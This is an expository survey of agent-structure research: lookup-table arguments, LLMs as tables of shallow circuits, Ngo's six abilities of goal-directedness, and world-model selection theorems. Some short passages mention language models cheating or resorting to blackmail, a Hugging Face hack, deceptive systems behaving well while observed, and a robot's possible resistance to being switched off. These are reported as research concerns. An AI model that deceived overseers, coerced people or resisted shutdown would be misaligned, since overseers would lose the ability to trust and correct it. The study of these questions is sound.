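### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

Researchers would have less need to look inside a system if they could infer its internal structure from its behaviour. In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question now known as the agent structure problem.

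The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists the action to take after every possible history. If someone copied all of a chess engine's responses into such a table, the table would play exactly as the engine does without considering any moves. Garrabrant didn't think this settled the matter, because the only way to fill in the table might be to use an agent. He suggested that the agent-like structure must be in the program itself, in its history, or in whatever process brought it to someone's attention. This version of the conjecture survives the counterexample but is less useful for forecasting, because knowing that an agent once filled in a table doesn't help anyone find a goal inside it.

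In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) wants a theorem about what is inside the system. It would show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of possible states, as engineers do when they land a probe in one chosen crater on Mars, then it very probably contains a world model and a search process. By a search process he means a component that accepts any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan, without necessarily checking every possible action, and that interacts with the rest of the system only in these two ways. This is close to what Carlsmith calls clean. Wentworth doesn't count results showing only that a system behaves as if it had such components, and he includes the standard coherence theorems among these.

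Wentworth's readers tried to find counterexamples. A virus can make people all over the world cough, and an automated hack can take over thousands of computers, though neither contains a plan. Others replied that this kind of steering isn't robust, because a vaccine would stop the virus, a software update would stop the hack, and neither the virus nor the hack could search for a way around the obstacle.

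A more troubling example was an algorithm that mixes modelling and planning. It starts with a plan and draws many possible world models at random. It then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, giving more weight to models that fit its observations, and repeats. The commenter who described it expected it to eventually reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then decides what to do. But it never stores an overall picture of the world that an engineer could find in its memory. It needs more computation, and the commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version keeps modelling and planning apart. Wentworth's conjecture might then hold for systems with limited computing power even if it fails in general.

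### Ruling out lookup tables

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Alex Altair, 2024) makes the question more precise. In his account, an agent has a world model, a component that plans, and a representation of its values. He imagines running every possible policy in a wide range of environments, discarding the ones that do badly, and asking what the rest have in common. The range has to be wide because simple tricks work in narrow ones. For example, a policy that always follows the left-hand wall will solve any maze without loops.

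This test would not exclude lookup tables, so Altair suggests also limiting the length of the program. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. If a system makes one of two possible observations at each step, a table that covers a hundred steps needs over 10³⁰ rows. A much shorter program can do equally well only by exploiting a pattern in its task. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued that the directions through one very long maze can take up more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training procedure that strongly favours short programs might produce the general method even if it uses only one maze.

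Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, worked out how short a table can be. Suppose its inputs and outputs make up N entries, and the *i*-th distinct entry occurs n_i times. However cleverly someone compresses the table, it will take up at least this many bits:

Σ n_i log₂(N / n_i)

If all the entries are different, this equals N log₂ N. So a 10,000-bit program that responds correctly to 502 inputs, with all 1,004 inputs and outputs different, can't be a lookup table, because the table alone would take up about 10,011 bits.

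This leaves largely open what the program is instead. As one of Harwood's readers remarked, almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup. A program might reduce a number to its last digit and then look up the square of that digit. Such a program exploits a pattern and works for every whole number, but it has nothing resembling a goal.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* goes slightly further, by measuring how a policy's performance grows as its environment gets larger and includes more goals. A lookup table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on a default action, after which its performance grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes that action. The essay shows that any finite machine that does better than every such policy must contain at least two loops, which let it treat endlessly many histories alike. It describes this as a long way from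 what an agent would need. *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) prove more substantial results, but these concern a system's predictions, not its goals or search.

Altair acknowledges that he has not defined the degree to which a policy is structured like an agent, so he doesn't yet have a conjecture that anyone could prove or refute. He would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

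### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

A language model is too small to be an ordinary lookup table, because its weights take up far less space than a table of every text it might receive. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, an essay of March 2026, proposes that a language model resembles a table of *shallow circuits*, which are small computations with only a few steps in a row. The network selects circuits that suit the text it receives and combines their results. It can hold far more circuits than it has neurons because the circuits overlap, with some error correction to stop them interfering. The essay's "extremely speculative" guess is that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

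A failed prediction motivated this theory. In 2019 its author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be almost uncontrollable optimisers, but language models didn't seem to be like that. When stuck on a problem, they often tried one strategy after another and made little use of the details of earlier failures. When they cheated or resorted to blackmail, they seemed to be acting opportunistically, without hiding what they had done or following a larger plan. If the theory is right, there may be no central objective to find. Given enough computing power, developers could make a model safe by strengthening its good circuits and weakening or deleting its bad ones.

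These are impressions of how models behave, and a poor planner might behave the same way. The hack of Hugging Face is also hard to describe as a series of opportunistic acts.

Several readers accepted the description of the circuits but not the conclusions. One pointed out that humans also rely mostly on shallow heuristics and have a very limited short-term memory. Another argued that human thoughts also come from fairly crude mechanisms, and that the whole can behave very differently from its parts. Enough simple circuits can in principle make up any program. Poggio and Buchet (2026) formalize this argument in *Associative Memories are Turing Complete*. They show that a machine built from memories that retrieve stored patterns can in theory compute anything an ordinary computer can. A system could therefore carry out a search using only lookups.

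The essay's author and readers also disagreed about how much information a model can carry from one step to the next. The author thought the bottleneck was severe, because each new word or piece of a word holds only about ten bits. Readers replied that a model can also use the results of its earlier internal computations, which hold far more. This is limited because information can only move from lower layers of the network to higher ones, and there are only about a hundred layers. On safety, one reader expected that correcting circuits one by one would ensure good behaviour only in situations like those in training.

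*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) has a similar name but is about behaviour. It claims that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Models should then do relatively badly at "chmess", which is chess with altered rules. This prediction is useful if someone defines "similar" in advance. Otherwise a defender can explain any success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar enough.

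The essay on shallow circuits predicted that progress under current methods would level off, which had not happened by the end of 2026. It also left open whether a model could carry out a search in its written reasoning. Models now write out long chains of reasoning and read them back, which allows many more steps in a row than a single pass through the network. A model might write down its task, list several approaches and compare them before choosing one. This would be close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a search, even if every circuit that produced the words was shallow. The objective would then be readable in the text, provided that the text reflects what determines the model's choice.

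## The six abilities in Ngo's account of goal-directedness

Ngo thinks that being goal-directed, like being intelligent, is a matter of applying a range of abilities. This lets a forecaster consider how a system might pursue a goal without first deciding whether it contains an explicit objective. *AGI safety from first principles* lists six abilities:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
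- **Planning:** it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it decides which of these plans is best by considering the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choice is sensitive to what plans would bring about far away and far in the future.
- **Unity:** all of it works towards carrying out the single plan it judges best. Ngo's own word for this is "coherence".
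- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans as circumstances change, instead of continuing the same patterns of behaviour.

Each ability comes in degrees. A system might consider ten plans or ten million, and look ahead by a minute or a century. Ngo calls the list "a good starting point" and doesn't claim it is precise or complete. He thinks the list helps show that agency requires a combination of abilities, so a system can fall short of full agency in many ways.

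### Capable systems that lack an ability

A model of physics or language trained only on descriptions of the world from the outside might learn to predict storms and elections very accurately without representing itself or its outputs. A traffic program with this limitation could recommend a quiet road to ten thousand drivers at once and fail to foresee the traffic jam this would cause. A system that doesn't represent itself also can't work out that it would achieve more by staying switched on. One of Ngo's readers expected self-awareness to develop more easily in robots, because a robot's body is present in every situation it deals with and often affects what happens.

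A very intelligent system will probably be able to plan well, but it may not always do so. Ngo imagines a question-answering system that considers only plans of the form "solve this part of the problem, then that part". People, too, often consider only things they have seen others do. A system can also write plans for others without acting on plans itself. For example, a language model might draft a ten-year strategy for a company without considering more than one way to answer the request.

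In moral philosophy, consequentialists believe that the moral value of an action depends only on its consequences. Ngo uses "consequentialist" for any agent whose preferences about actions depend mainly on their consequences, whether or not those preferences are moral ones. People are only partly consequentialist in this sense, because they also follow rules, for example by keeping a promise when breaking it would do more good. One reader added that people often act out of habit or instinct, copy each other, or do things that feel rewarding in themselves.

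Psychologists can test for something close to consequentialism in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make it ill after it eats that food, so that it no longer wants any. When the rat next has access to the lever, it may press less or carry on as before. The philosopher Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes the two kinds of control that such experiments distinguish. Under goal-directed control, an animal represents how likely each outcome *o* is to follow from an action *a*, and separately represents how much it values that outcome, V(o). It can then calculate the value of the action:

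Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) V(o)

Suppose pressing the lever produces food nine times out of ten, and the food used to be worth 10 to the rat but is now worth −5. The value of pressing drops at once from 9 to −4.5. Under habitual control, the rat has learned only that pressing is worth 9, so it keeps pressing until new experience corrects this.

A lack of scale can be hard to notice in a system that does its immediate job well. A program that runs a factory might meet every day's orders while wearing out the machines. It may even predict the wear, but its choices lack scale if this prediction never affects them.

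In Ngo's account, an agent lacks unity when its goals change a lot over time or when its quick impulses conflict with its slower reasoning, as when someone sets an early alarm to go running and then turns it off to sleep. Such conflicts may be an accident of human evolution, but he thinks AI systems could also develop separate parts that work against each other. In more recent work on what he calls coalitional agency, Ngo treats even a unified agent as a group of subagents with their own goals, and attributes its unity to their cooperation.

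The standard example of inflexibility is a digger wasp that checks its burrow before dragging in its prey. In a well-known account, an experimenter kept moving the prey a short distance away, and the wasp repeated the check dozens of times. Much more capable systems could also be inflexible if one initial plan is usually enough in their environment, or if planning takes time away from acting. Ngo also imagines many AI systems making a plan together and giving it to a single system that can carry it out but can't rethink it very well.

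### Rating some familiar systems

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of the six abilities, a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, and most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and unified to various degrees. The table's ratings for other abilities and systems are rough and are not Ngo's.

| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Unity | Flexibility |
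|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| Satellite navigator | none | slight | some | slight | slight | slight |
| Question-answering system | slight | some | none | none | some | some |
| Rat | some | slight | some | slight | some | some |
| Person | strong | strong | some | strong | some | strong |
| Group of specialised AI systems | some | strong | strong | strong | some | some |

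The calculator does whatever sum someone enters, so it has no plans to compare or adapt. The navigator compares many routes, recommends the fastest, and changes its recommendation when traffic builds up. But it plans only road routes, and only for the current journey.

The question-answering system in the table splits a question into parts and gives the answer it considers most accurate. It may know a lot about the distant future, but its answers don't depend on the effects they will have. Ngo thinks such a system could lack either planning or consequentialism. One reader doubted this for a superintelligent system, because questions about the results of long-term action would require it to plan on someone else's behalf. It might still lack consequentialism in Ngo's sense if it compared those plans only to find the correct answer, not to choose the answer with the best effects.

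The rat gets some credit for consequentialism because it may stop pressing the lever once it no longer wants the food, but it probably doesn't plan for next year. People can plan centuries ahead and change their plans when they fail. They rate lower on consequentialism because they follow rules, and on unity because they turn off alarms they set themselves.

Dung's rule for comparing agents also works here. One system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The person therefore has more agency than the rat, and the rat has more than the navigator. But the rule doesn't rank the navigator against the question-answering system, because the navigator is more consequentialist and the question-answering system is better at planning.

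### Groups as agents

The group in the table is four AI systems that run an investment fund. One predicts prices, another proposes long sequences of trades, a third estimates the profit from each plan, and a fourth carries out the best plan and reports any problems. Alone, none of them would score highly on most of the six abilities, but as a group they can make and carry out plans that span years. Ngo sees no reason why a single neural network must have all six abilities.

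He thinks specialisation could help with safety, because people might be able to use some members of such a group without the rest. One reader worried that someone could easily put the parts together. For example, a trading program of modest ability could ask a superintelligent question-answering system how to make the most profit. These views are compatible, because a system that is harmless when it only answers questions might still do the planning for a dangerous group.

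If a group contains only copies of one system, studying the original may be enough to predict how goal-directed the group will be, because the copies should understand each other well and largely share the same goals. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ngo expected groups like this because copying a trained model is very cheap. He doubted that having many systems would make people much safer than having one, since the copies should be as obedient as the original.

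For other groups, goal-directedness depends a lot on how the members interacted in training. Members that have learned to cooperate might form a goal-directed group even if none of them is very agentic alone. Competition would make the group less unified and could teach each member to seek influence over the others. Members that have never interacted would have to rely on general skills to cooperate. Ngo notes that AI systems could make promises more credible by sending each other copies of themselves to inspect, which people can't do. But people have other ways to show commitment, such as putting themselves in physical danger.

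Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a group can be an agent in its own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews the debate about corporations. French argued in 1979 that a corporation's structure and decision-making rules turn its members' intentions into a decision of the corporation itself. Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. A forecaster can use Ngo's list without settling this question. If a company replaces its chief executive and half its staff and still carries out the same plan to expand, its abilities as a whole are worth rating.

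### Shimi's objections

Shimi's objection that the first three abilities just describe an optimiser has some merit, because the system still needs a way to judge how good its choices are. But fewer systems have Ngo's full combination of abilities than meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. The delivery program and gradient descent both meet that definition, yet neither understands that it is part of the world. So even if Ngo hasn't explained what it is to have an objective, he has distinguished these programs from the kind of planner that worries him.

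Shimi also doubted that limiting a system's plans would stop it from being goal-directed. The system might pursue the same goal with fewer options, and the limit might only make a deceptive plan harder to carry out. Ngo agreed that a system lacking one ability could still be goal-directed, and said that the lack was only one contributing factor.

Shimi found the definition of scale confusing, because being "sensitive" to long-term effects could mean preferring long-term plans, giving distant outcomes as much weight as near ones, or something else. Ngo replied that he meant only that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes lead to different choices now. This is a weak requirement, which an agent could meet even if it gave each year's outcomes 10% less weight than the previous year's. An outcome a century away would then get 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its full weight, or about 1/38,000,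 but it could still change the agent's choice if enough were at stake. Shimi pointed out that a system that favours the long term in one case is very different from one that focuses on it.

In another exchange, Ngo said that if he wanted to put a cup on a table and had to bring about world peace first, he would give up. He understood the goal as having implicit limits on which cup, which table and what kinds of action, but someone else could want the cup on the table without those limits. He conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad name for this difference, because it depends on how an agent thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself.

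A reader suggested treating this as a difference in agency instead. If one system proves a theorem by thinking and another first turns a galaxy into a supercomputer, the reader would say they share a goal but the second has more agency, because it considers more varied plans on a larger scale. Ngo would say their goals may differ, as in his example of the system that solves mathematics problems. To predict what each system will do, we need to know the limits on its plans, and either description can include those limits.

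Shimi's last objection was that an agent shouldn't need to keep one goal forever to count as goal-directed, though he thought agents that do so are especially dangerous. Ngo agreed, and satisfied Shimi by clarifying that, in his account, a system is goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the abilities, and that it needs to keep a goal only for "more than a few minutes".

### Whether the abilities develop together

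The six abilities are not completely independent, because several of the definitions refer to plans. A system that never considers plans can't be unified behind the best one or adapt it when circumstances change. Shimi asked whether a system needs self-awareness and planning to be consequentialist, and it seems to need very little of either. The navigator compares routes by their outcomes without representing itself, and a rat can choose between two levers without thinking past the next bite of food. So beyond a low level of each ability, a system could have much more of one than another.

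Whether the six abilities tend to increase together matters for forecasting. If a system's score on each ability were unrelated to its scores on the others, the chance that one of two systems would beat the other on all six would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so very few pairs of systems could be ranked by how agentic they are. If the abilities tend to increase together, a single scale would work much better, and a system that had several of them would probably soon acquire the rest.

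Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, compared the abilities to sliders and asked Ngo how they fit with Yudkowsky's view that very capable systems will have one natural way of shaping the world towards their goals. Ngo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about extreme levels of intelligence. If an AI system is good at finding intermediate steps towards a goal, making an exception for steps that involve manipulating people would be increasingly unnatural for it. If the system is also good at generalising, its developers would struggle to stop it from generalising a small goal into a large one.

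Ngo was less sure that the abilities are so closely linked in systems at the human level or somewhat above it. Evolution made people good at gathering resources and fighting, and mathematical ability was a by-product. AI systems might have different strengths. Ngo hoped, from this analogy alone, that they would surpass people at useful research before surpassing them at seeking power.

### Necessary, sufficient, or incomplete?

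On Ngo's account, a system has to score highly on most of the six abilities, but no single one is strictly necessary. Two of them, scale and self-awareness, seem unimportant for ordinary goals. A mouse can look for cheese without caring about next year, and a chess program can aim to win without knowing that it is a program.

Self-awareness and scale matter more for the power-seeking agency that worries Ngo. A system can't reason about its own survival without representing itself, and it has little use for the world's resources unless its goals are large-scale. The list is therefore more useful for identifying agents that might seek power than for defining what it is to have a goal.

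The six abilities might not be enough to produce any particular behaviour. A system could understand its place in the world and compare millions of plans, but be indifferent between all their outcomes and so have no reason to choose one plan over another. The account rules this out only if consequentialism includes preferring some outcomes to others.

One reader similarly complained that the list leaves out emotion. Every known agent is a living thing, and feelings such as pain and pleasure help determine what living things pursue. Ngo's list requires some way of valuing outcomes, but it doesn't have to involve feelings. Dung also leaves conscious experience out of his definition of agency, partly because it is so hard to investigate. The complaint is more convincing as a point about where goals come from. People's emotions help explain why they look after their children, but nothing on the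 list would explain an AI system's goals in the same way.

Memory is another candidate for the list. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) examines 21 works on the features of AI agents and finds that several include memory, under various names. A system that forgets its plan halfway through can't finish it, and Dung points out that a chatbot that retains nothing between conversations is severely limited in planning over long periods. In the AXRP interview, Ngo named memory as a component of general intelligence. He presents the six abilities as additions to intelligence, which may explain why memory isn't among them. But he also named planning in the same sentence of the interview, and planning is on the list.

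Commitment is harder to fit into Ngo's list. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intending to do something involves more than wanting to do it. Someone who intends to drive to Madrid stops weighing up other destinations and considers only options that fit with the trip. Without some commitment, flexibility could become a weakness, because a driver who reconsidered the whole trip at every junction might never arrive. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists a similar ability, goal persistence, which means changing strategy when an approach fails but keeping the goal. Ngo's definition of unity partly covers commitment, since the system has to carry out the plan it judges best, but his list doesn't specify how good a reason the system should need to change its mind.

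### Comparison with other accounts

In 2021 Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed the literature on goal-directedness and found five properties that a definition might have to account for. They presented these as tests to start a discussion, without endorsing them all.

1. The system's goals come from a restricted set, so that not every utility function counts as a goal.
2. Attributing goals to the system helps to explain and predict its behaviour.
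3. The system adapts its behaviour to changes in its environment.
4. It considers the long-term consequences of its actions.
5. The more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it achieves its goals.

Flexibility matches the third property and scale matches the fourth. The reviewers found that only writing on AI safety emphasizes the fourth, while psychologists and Dennett give it no special importance. They were surprised by self-awareness on Ngo's list, because nobody else they had read made goal-directedness depend on it. Both findings support the idea that Ngo's list is partly about danger.

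They thought efficiency should follow from planning, consequentialism and flexibility together. But an agent could be inefficient on purpose. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" choose at random from, say, the best 5% of actions instead of always taking the best one. This approach is meant to achieve a goal without the side effects of pursuing it as hard as possible.

Ngo addresses the first property by claiming that a system's goals are made up of its own concepts, including rules about how to act. The reviewers found this hard to evaluate because researchers don't yet have a good account of what concepts a system forms.

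Dung describes agency with five dimensions of his own, which only partly overlap with Ngo's abilities:

| Dung's dimension | What it measures | Closest of Ngo's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out certain states; at a high level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Consequentialism |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without being prompted; at a high level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Flexibility, in part |
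| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | None |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Planning and scale |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons for acting | Self-awareness, in part |

Dung sets a low bar for the first dimension, goal-directedness. Following Dennett, he attributes goals to a system if doing so helps to predict, understand or control it. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a calculator doesn't because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. Dung argues that the other four dimensions require at least this minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moves at random may start by itself and knock things over, but its activity has no purpose.

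Dung's planning dimension also differs from Ngo's. For Dung, a system has a minimal degree of planning if it has learned to value things that will be useful later, and he thinks ordinary reinforcement learning is enough for this. Such a system might give up a small reward now for a larger one later without comparing two plans, so Ngo would rate it low on planning.

The largest difference is that Ngo's list leaves out efficacy, because it describes a system's cognition. Dung accepts that a person who is completely paralysed except for their eyes has less agency in this respect, although their thinking is unaffected. Similarly, developers could greatly increase a language model's efficacy by connecting it to a bank account, without changing the model. Someone assessing danger needs to know about both cognition and efficacy, since people can stop helping a system that depends on them. Dung cautions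 that such a system might still deceive the people it relies on, or find ways to become more independent.

Lists written with regulation in mind also tend to cover a system's position in the world. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), from which Dung took his definition of planning, includes how directly a system affects the world. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes autonomy and efficacy, along with the complexity of a system's goals and the generality of its abilities.

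Fourie's typology sorts agents into types along three dimensions, but doesn't measure how much agency they have. An agent can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation that signs contracts is a collective, legal, non-human agent, and Fourie considers this combination conventional. An individual AI system with legal agency would be controversial. It could create rights and duties through its own actions, which Fourie suggests might be worth considering where nobody can trace a system's behaviour to a human decision. The typology may help a court decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't help to predict behaviour, because legal recognition doesn't change a system's abilities.

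### What the list predicts

Suppose a warehouse robot has the goal of delivering parcels, and an engineer walks over to switch it off. The robot might not resist, for several reasons. If it lacks self-awareness, it won't connect the engineer's approach with undelivered parcels. If it plans only routes between shelves, it won't consider blocking the engineer. If it isn't consequentialist, it may follow a rule to stop when told. If its goal covers only the parcel it is carrying, it has no reason to resist once it has put the parcel down. If it lacks unity, one part may steer toward the exit while another shuts down the motors. If it is inflexible, it will continue its round until the engineer switches it off.

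A forecaster can therefore use the list to rule out some behaviour, even in situations that nobody has seen, but only if they know that the robot's limits will still apply there. A robot that has planned only routes inside the warehouse may consider other options when someone stands in its way.

Shimi, Campolo and Collman thought Ngo's list was less useful for prediction than Dennett's intentional stance, because it concerns how goal-directedness arises more than what a goal-directed system will do. Ngo replied that the intentional stance predicts what a system will do next from its past behaviour, whereas he wanted to use how people will train future systems to predict their behaviour before anyone has observed it. He added that a deceptive system might behave well while people watched it, and that developers who found a dangerous system would need to know what in its training had made it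 dangerous.

Shimi thought researchers should first find a definition of goal-directedness that they could check by looking inside a system, and only then study how training produces it. Ngo preferred to move back and forth between definitions and examples. Both approaches face the same difficulty, because there are not yet units for measuring the abilities on Ngo's list, such as unity. Ngo also doesn't say what level of these abilities would make a system dangerous.

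Even precise measurements of all six abilities would not show what a system's goals are. The warehouse robot could score highly on all six and still help the engineer find the switch, if its goal were to do what the staff want. Ngo similarly points out that a highly agentic AI system whose goal is to remain subordinate to people might never try to gain influence over them. Conversely, a system whose goal was power for its own sake might seek it even with few of the six abilities.

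## What theorems say a competent agent must have

Ngo drew up his list of abilities by thinking about examples. Other researchers have tried to prove that any system that does well at a wide enough range of tasks must have certain internal structures. They call their results selection theorems, because a process that selects for success, such as evolution or training, would select systems with those structures. Most of the results concern world models.

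### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proved an early and much-cited theorem of this kind. It is about regulators, which keep something steady despite disturbances. For example, a heating controller measures the weather S and selects a response R, and together these determine the indoor temperature Z. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes Z as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the entropy H(Z).

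Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes turns the heating on, bringing the house to 20°C, and sometimes leaves it off, leaving the house at 12°C. It could make the temperature more predictable by always turning the heating on if 20°C is the more common temperature overall, or always leaving it off if 12°C is. A regulator that varies its response like this is therefore not one of the best. One of the best regulators could still alternate between two responses that lead to the same temperature, but Conant and Ashby dismiss this as unnecessary complexity.

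In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the regulator's behaviour (R) is a function of the system's state (S), and this is all they mean by calling the regulator a model of the system. They nevertheless concluded that successful regulation requires modelling, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

But a function can give the same value for every input. In a house so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, a heater stuck on one setting keeps the temperature perfectly steady. The heater satisfies the theorem without containing any information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result neat but largely unrelated to models. It also gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as successful under the theorem because the temperature is predictable. Thobani (2024), in *A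 Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model must make predictions that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. The paper proves that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. But as with Dennett's intentional stance, an interpretation can be useful without matching anything inside the agent.

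Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) by having the information arrive in two stages. For example, a doctor examines a patient in the morning and leaves a short note for a colleague. In the afternoon, the colleague must make one decision, such as whether to operate or whether to send the patient home, knowing only what the note says and which decision is needed. The doctor doesn't know which decision it will be, so the note must preserve everything relevant to any of them. Wentworth assumes that the colleague always makes the best possible decision, that the note is as short as this allows, and that the possible decisions are varied enough for any difference in the patient's likely condition to matter to at least one of them. He proves that the note must then be equivalent to a list of the patient's possible conditions with the probability of each, which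 is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

### Using goals as bets

Real agents make mistakes and store information they don't need. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind require only that an agent be reasonably good at a wide range of goals. Their agent acts in a world with finitely many states and always sees which state the world is in. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

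The simplest goals are to reach a state, or to take an action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a robot's goal might be to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three in this example.

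Someone gives the agent a goal, and it chooses its actions based on that goal. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't require the agent to have beliefs, make plans or maximise utility.

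The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose we want to know how likely a stiff door is to open when a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to raise one arm and then push the door ten times. If it raised its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it raised its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A robot that is good at such goals will usually raise the arm that goes with the more likely result. The table shows the chances for a door that opens 70% of the time.

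| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better arm to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches bets when *k* reaches 7, which gives us the probability we wanted, 7 out of 10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch too early or too late, because it can choose the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. That condition holds only when *k* is 6 or 7, so the agent must switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, we could build a complete world model from the agent's choices alone.

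This is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, since we know the agent's goal and use its behaviour to infer how the world works. Richens and colleagues need to know how the agent behaves across many goals, just as Amin and Singh needed to know how it behaves across many environments.

### How accurate the model must be

If P is the real probability and P̂ is the estimate, then Richens and colleagues prove that:

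|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push of the door adds two sub-goals, one for pushing and one for the result. Raising an arm once adds one more, so a goal with five pushes has a depth of 11 and a goal with fifty pushes has a depth of 101. For a door that opens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the greatest possible error is about 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101.

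Even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But if it can maintain that rate for goals with a depth of 901, the error in its model is again at most 0.07.

Rare events are an exception. If the door opens with probability 0.01, the error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 can reach 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the door ever opens.

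The researchers tested a version of their procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and those with longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure's estimates were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank as depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

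Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about myopic agents, which are good only at goals they must achieve in their next step. For example, a robot that must open a door immediately by pressing one of two buttons needs to know only which button is more likely to work. It will press the same one whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%. They prove that we can't usefully narrow down any of the probabilities from even a perfect myopic agent's choices. A myopic agent may still have a world model, but it could do equally well without one.

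An agent with wrong beliefs about the world may fail at many of its goals. But if it pursues them competently by the standards of its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. They would be more useful to a forecaster than the true probabilities, because the agent will act on what it believes. In practice, few agents could be questioned so thoroughly. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and fifty pushes for each would require about 100,000 different goals.

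In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) found simpler bets that reveal more. The robot might have to bet either that the door will open several times in a row or that it will stay shut once. If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent will bet on three openings in a row (a 34% chance) over one failure to open (30%), but it will bet on one failure over four openings in a row (24%). These two choices are enough to show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

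### When agents fail some tasks or choose at random

Most real agents do well at many tasks and badly at a few, and many choose partly at random. Aran Nayebi's theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know* cover these agents too. Nayebi measures performance by average regret, the fraction by which an agent falls short of the best achievable chance of success, averaged over a range of bets.

Suppose an event has a probability *p* of more than a half, and an agent bets against it with probability *w*. The agent wins with probability p(1 − w) + (1 − p)w, while the best possible agent wins with probability *p*. The regret is therefore:

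δ = w(2p − 1) / p

For an event with an 80% chance, an agent that bets the wrong way 20% of the time has a regret of 0.15, so an agent whose regret is at most 0.15 bets the wrong way at most 20% of the time. For an event with a 51% chance, even an agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but not that it can tell which of two almost equally likely outcomes is more likely.

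This reasoning also works for averages. Suppose an agent's average regret is 0.05 and half of its bets are on events with a chance of at least 80% or at most 20%. On those bets, it can choose the less likely side at most about 13% of the time on average.

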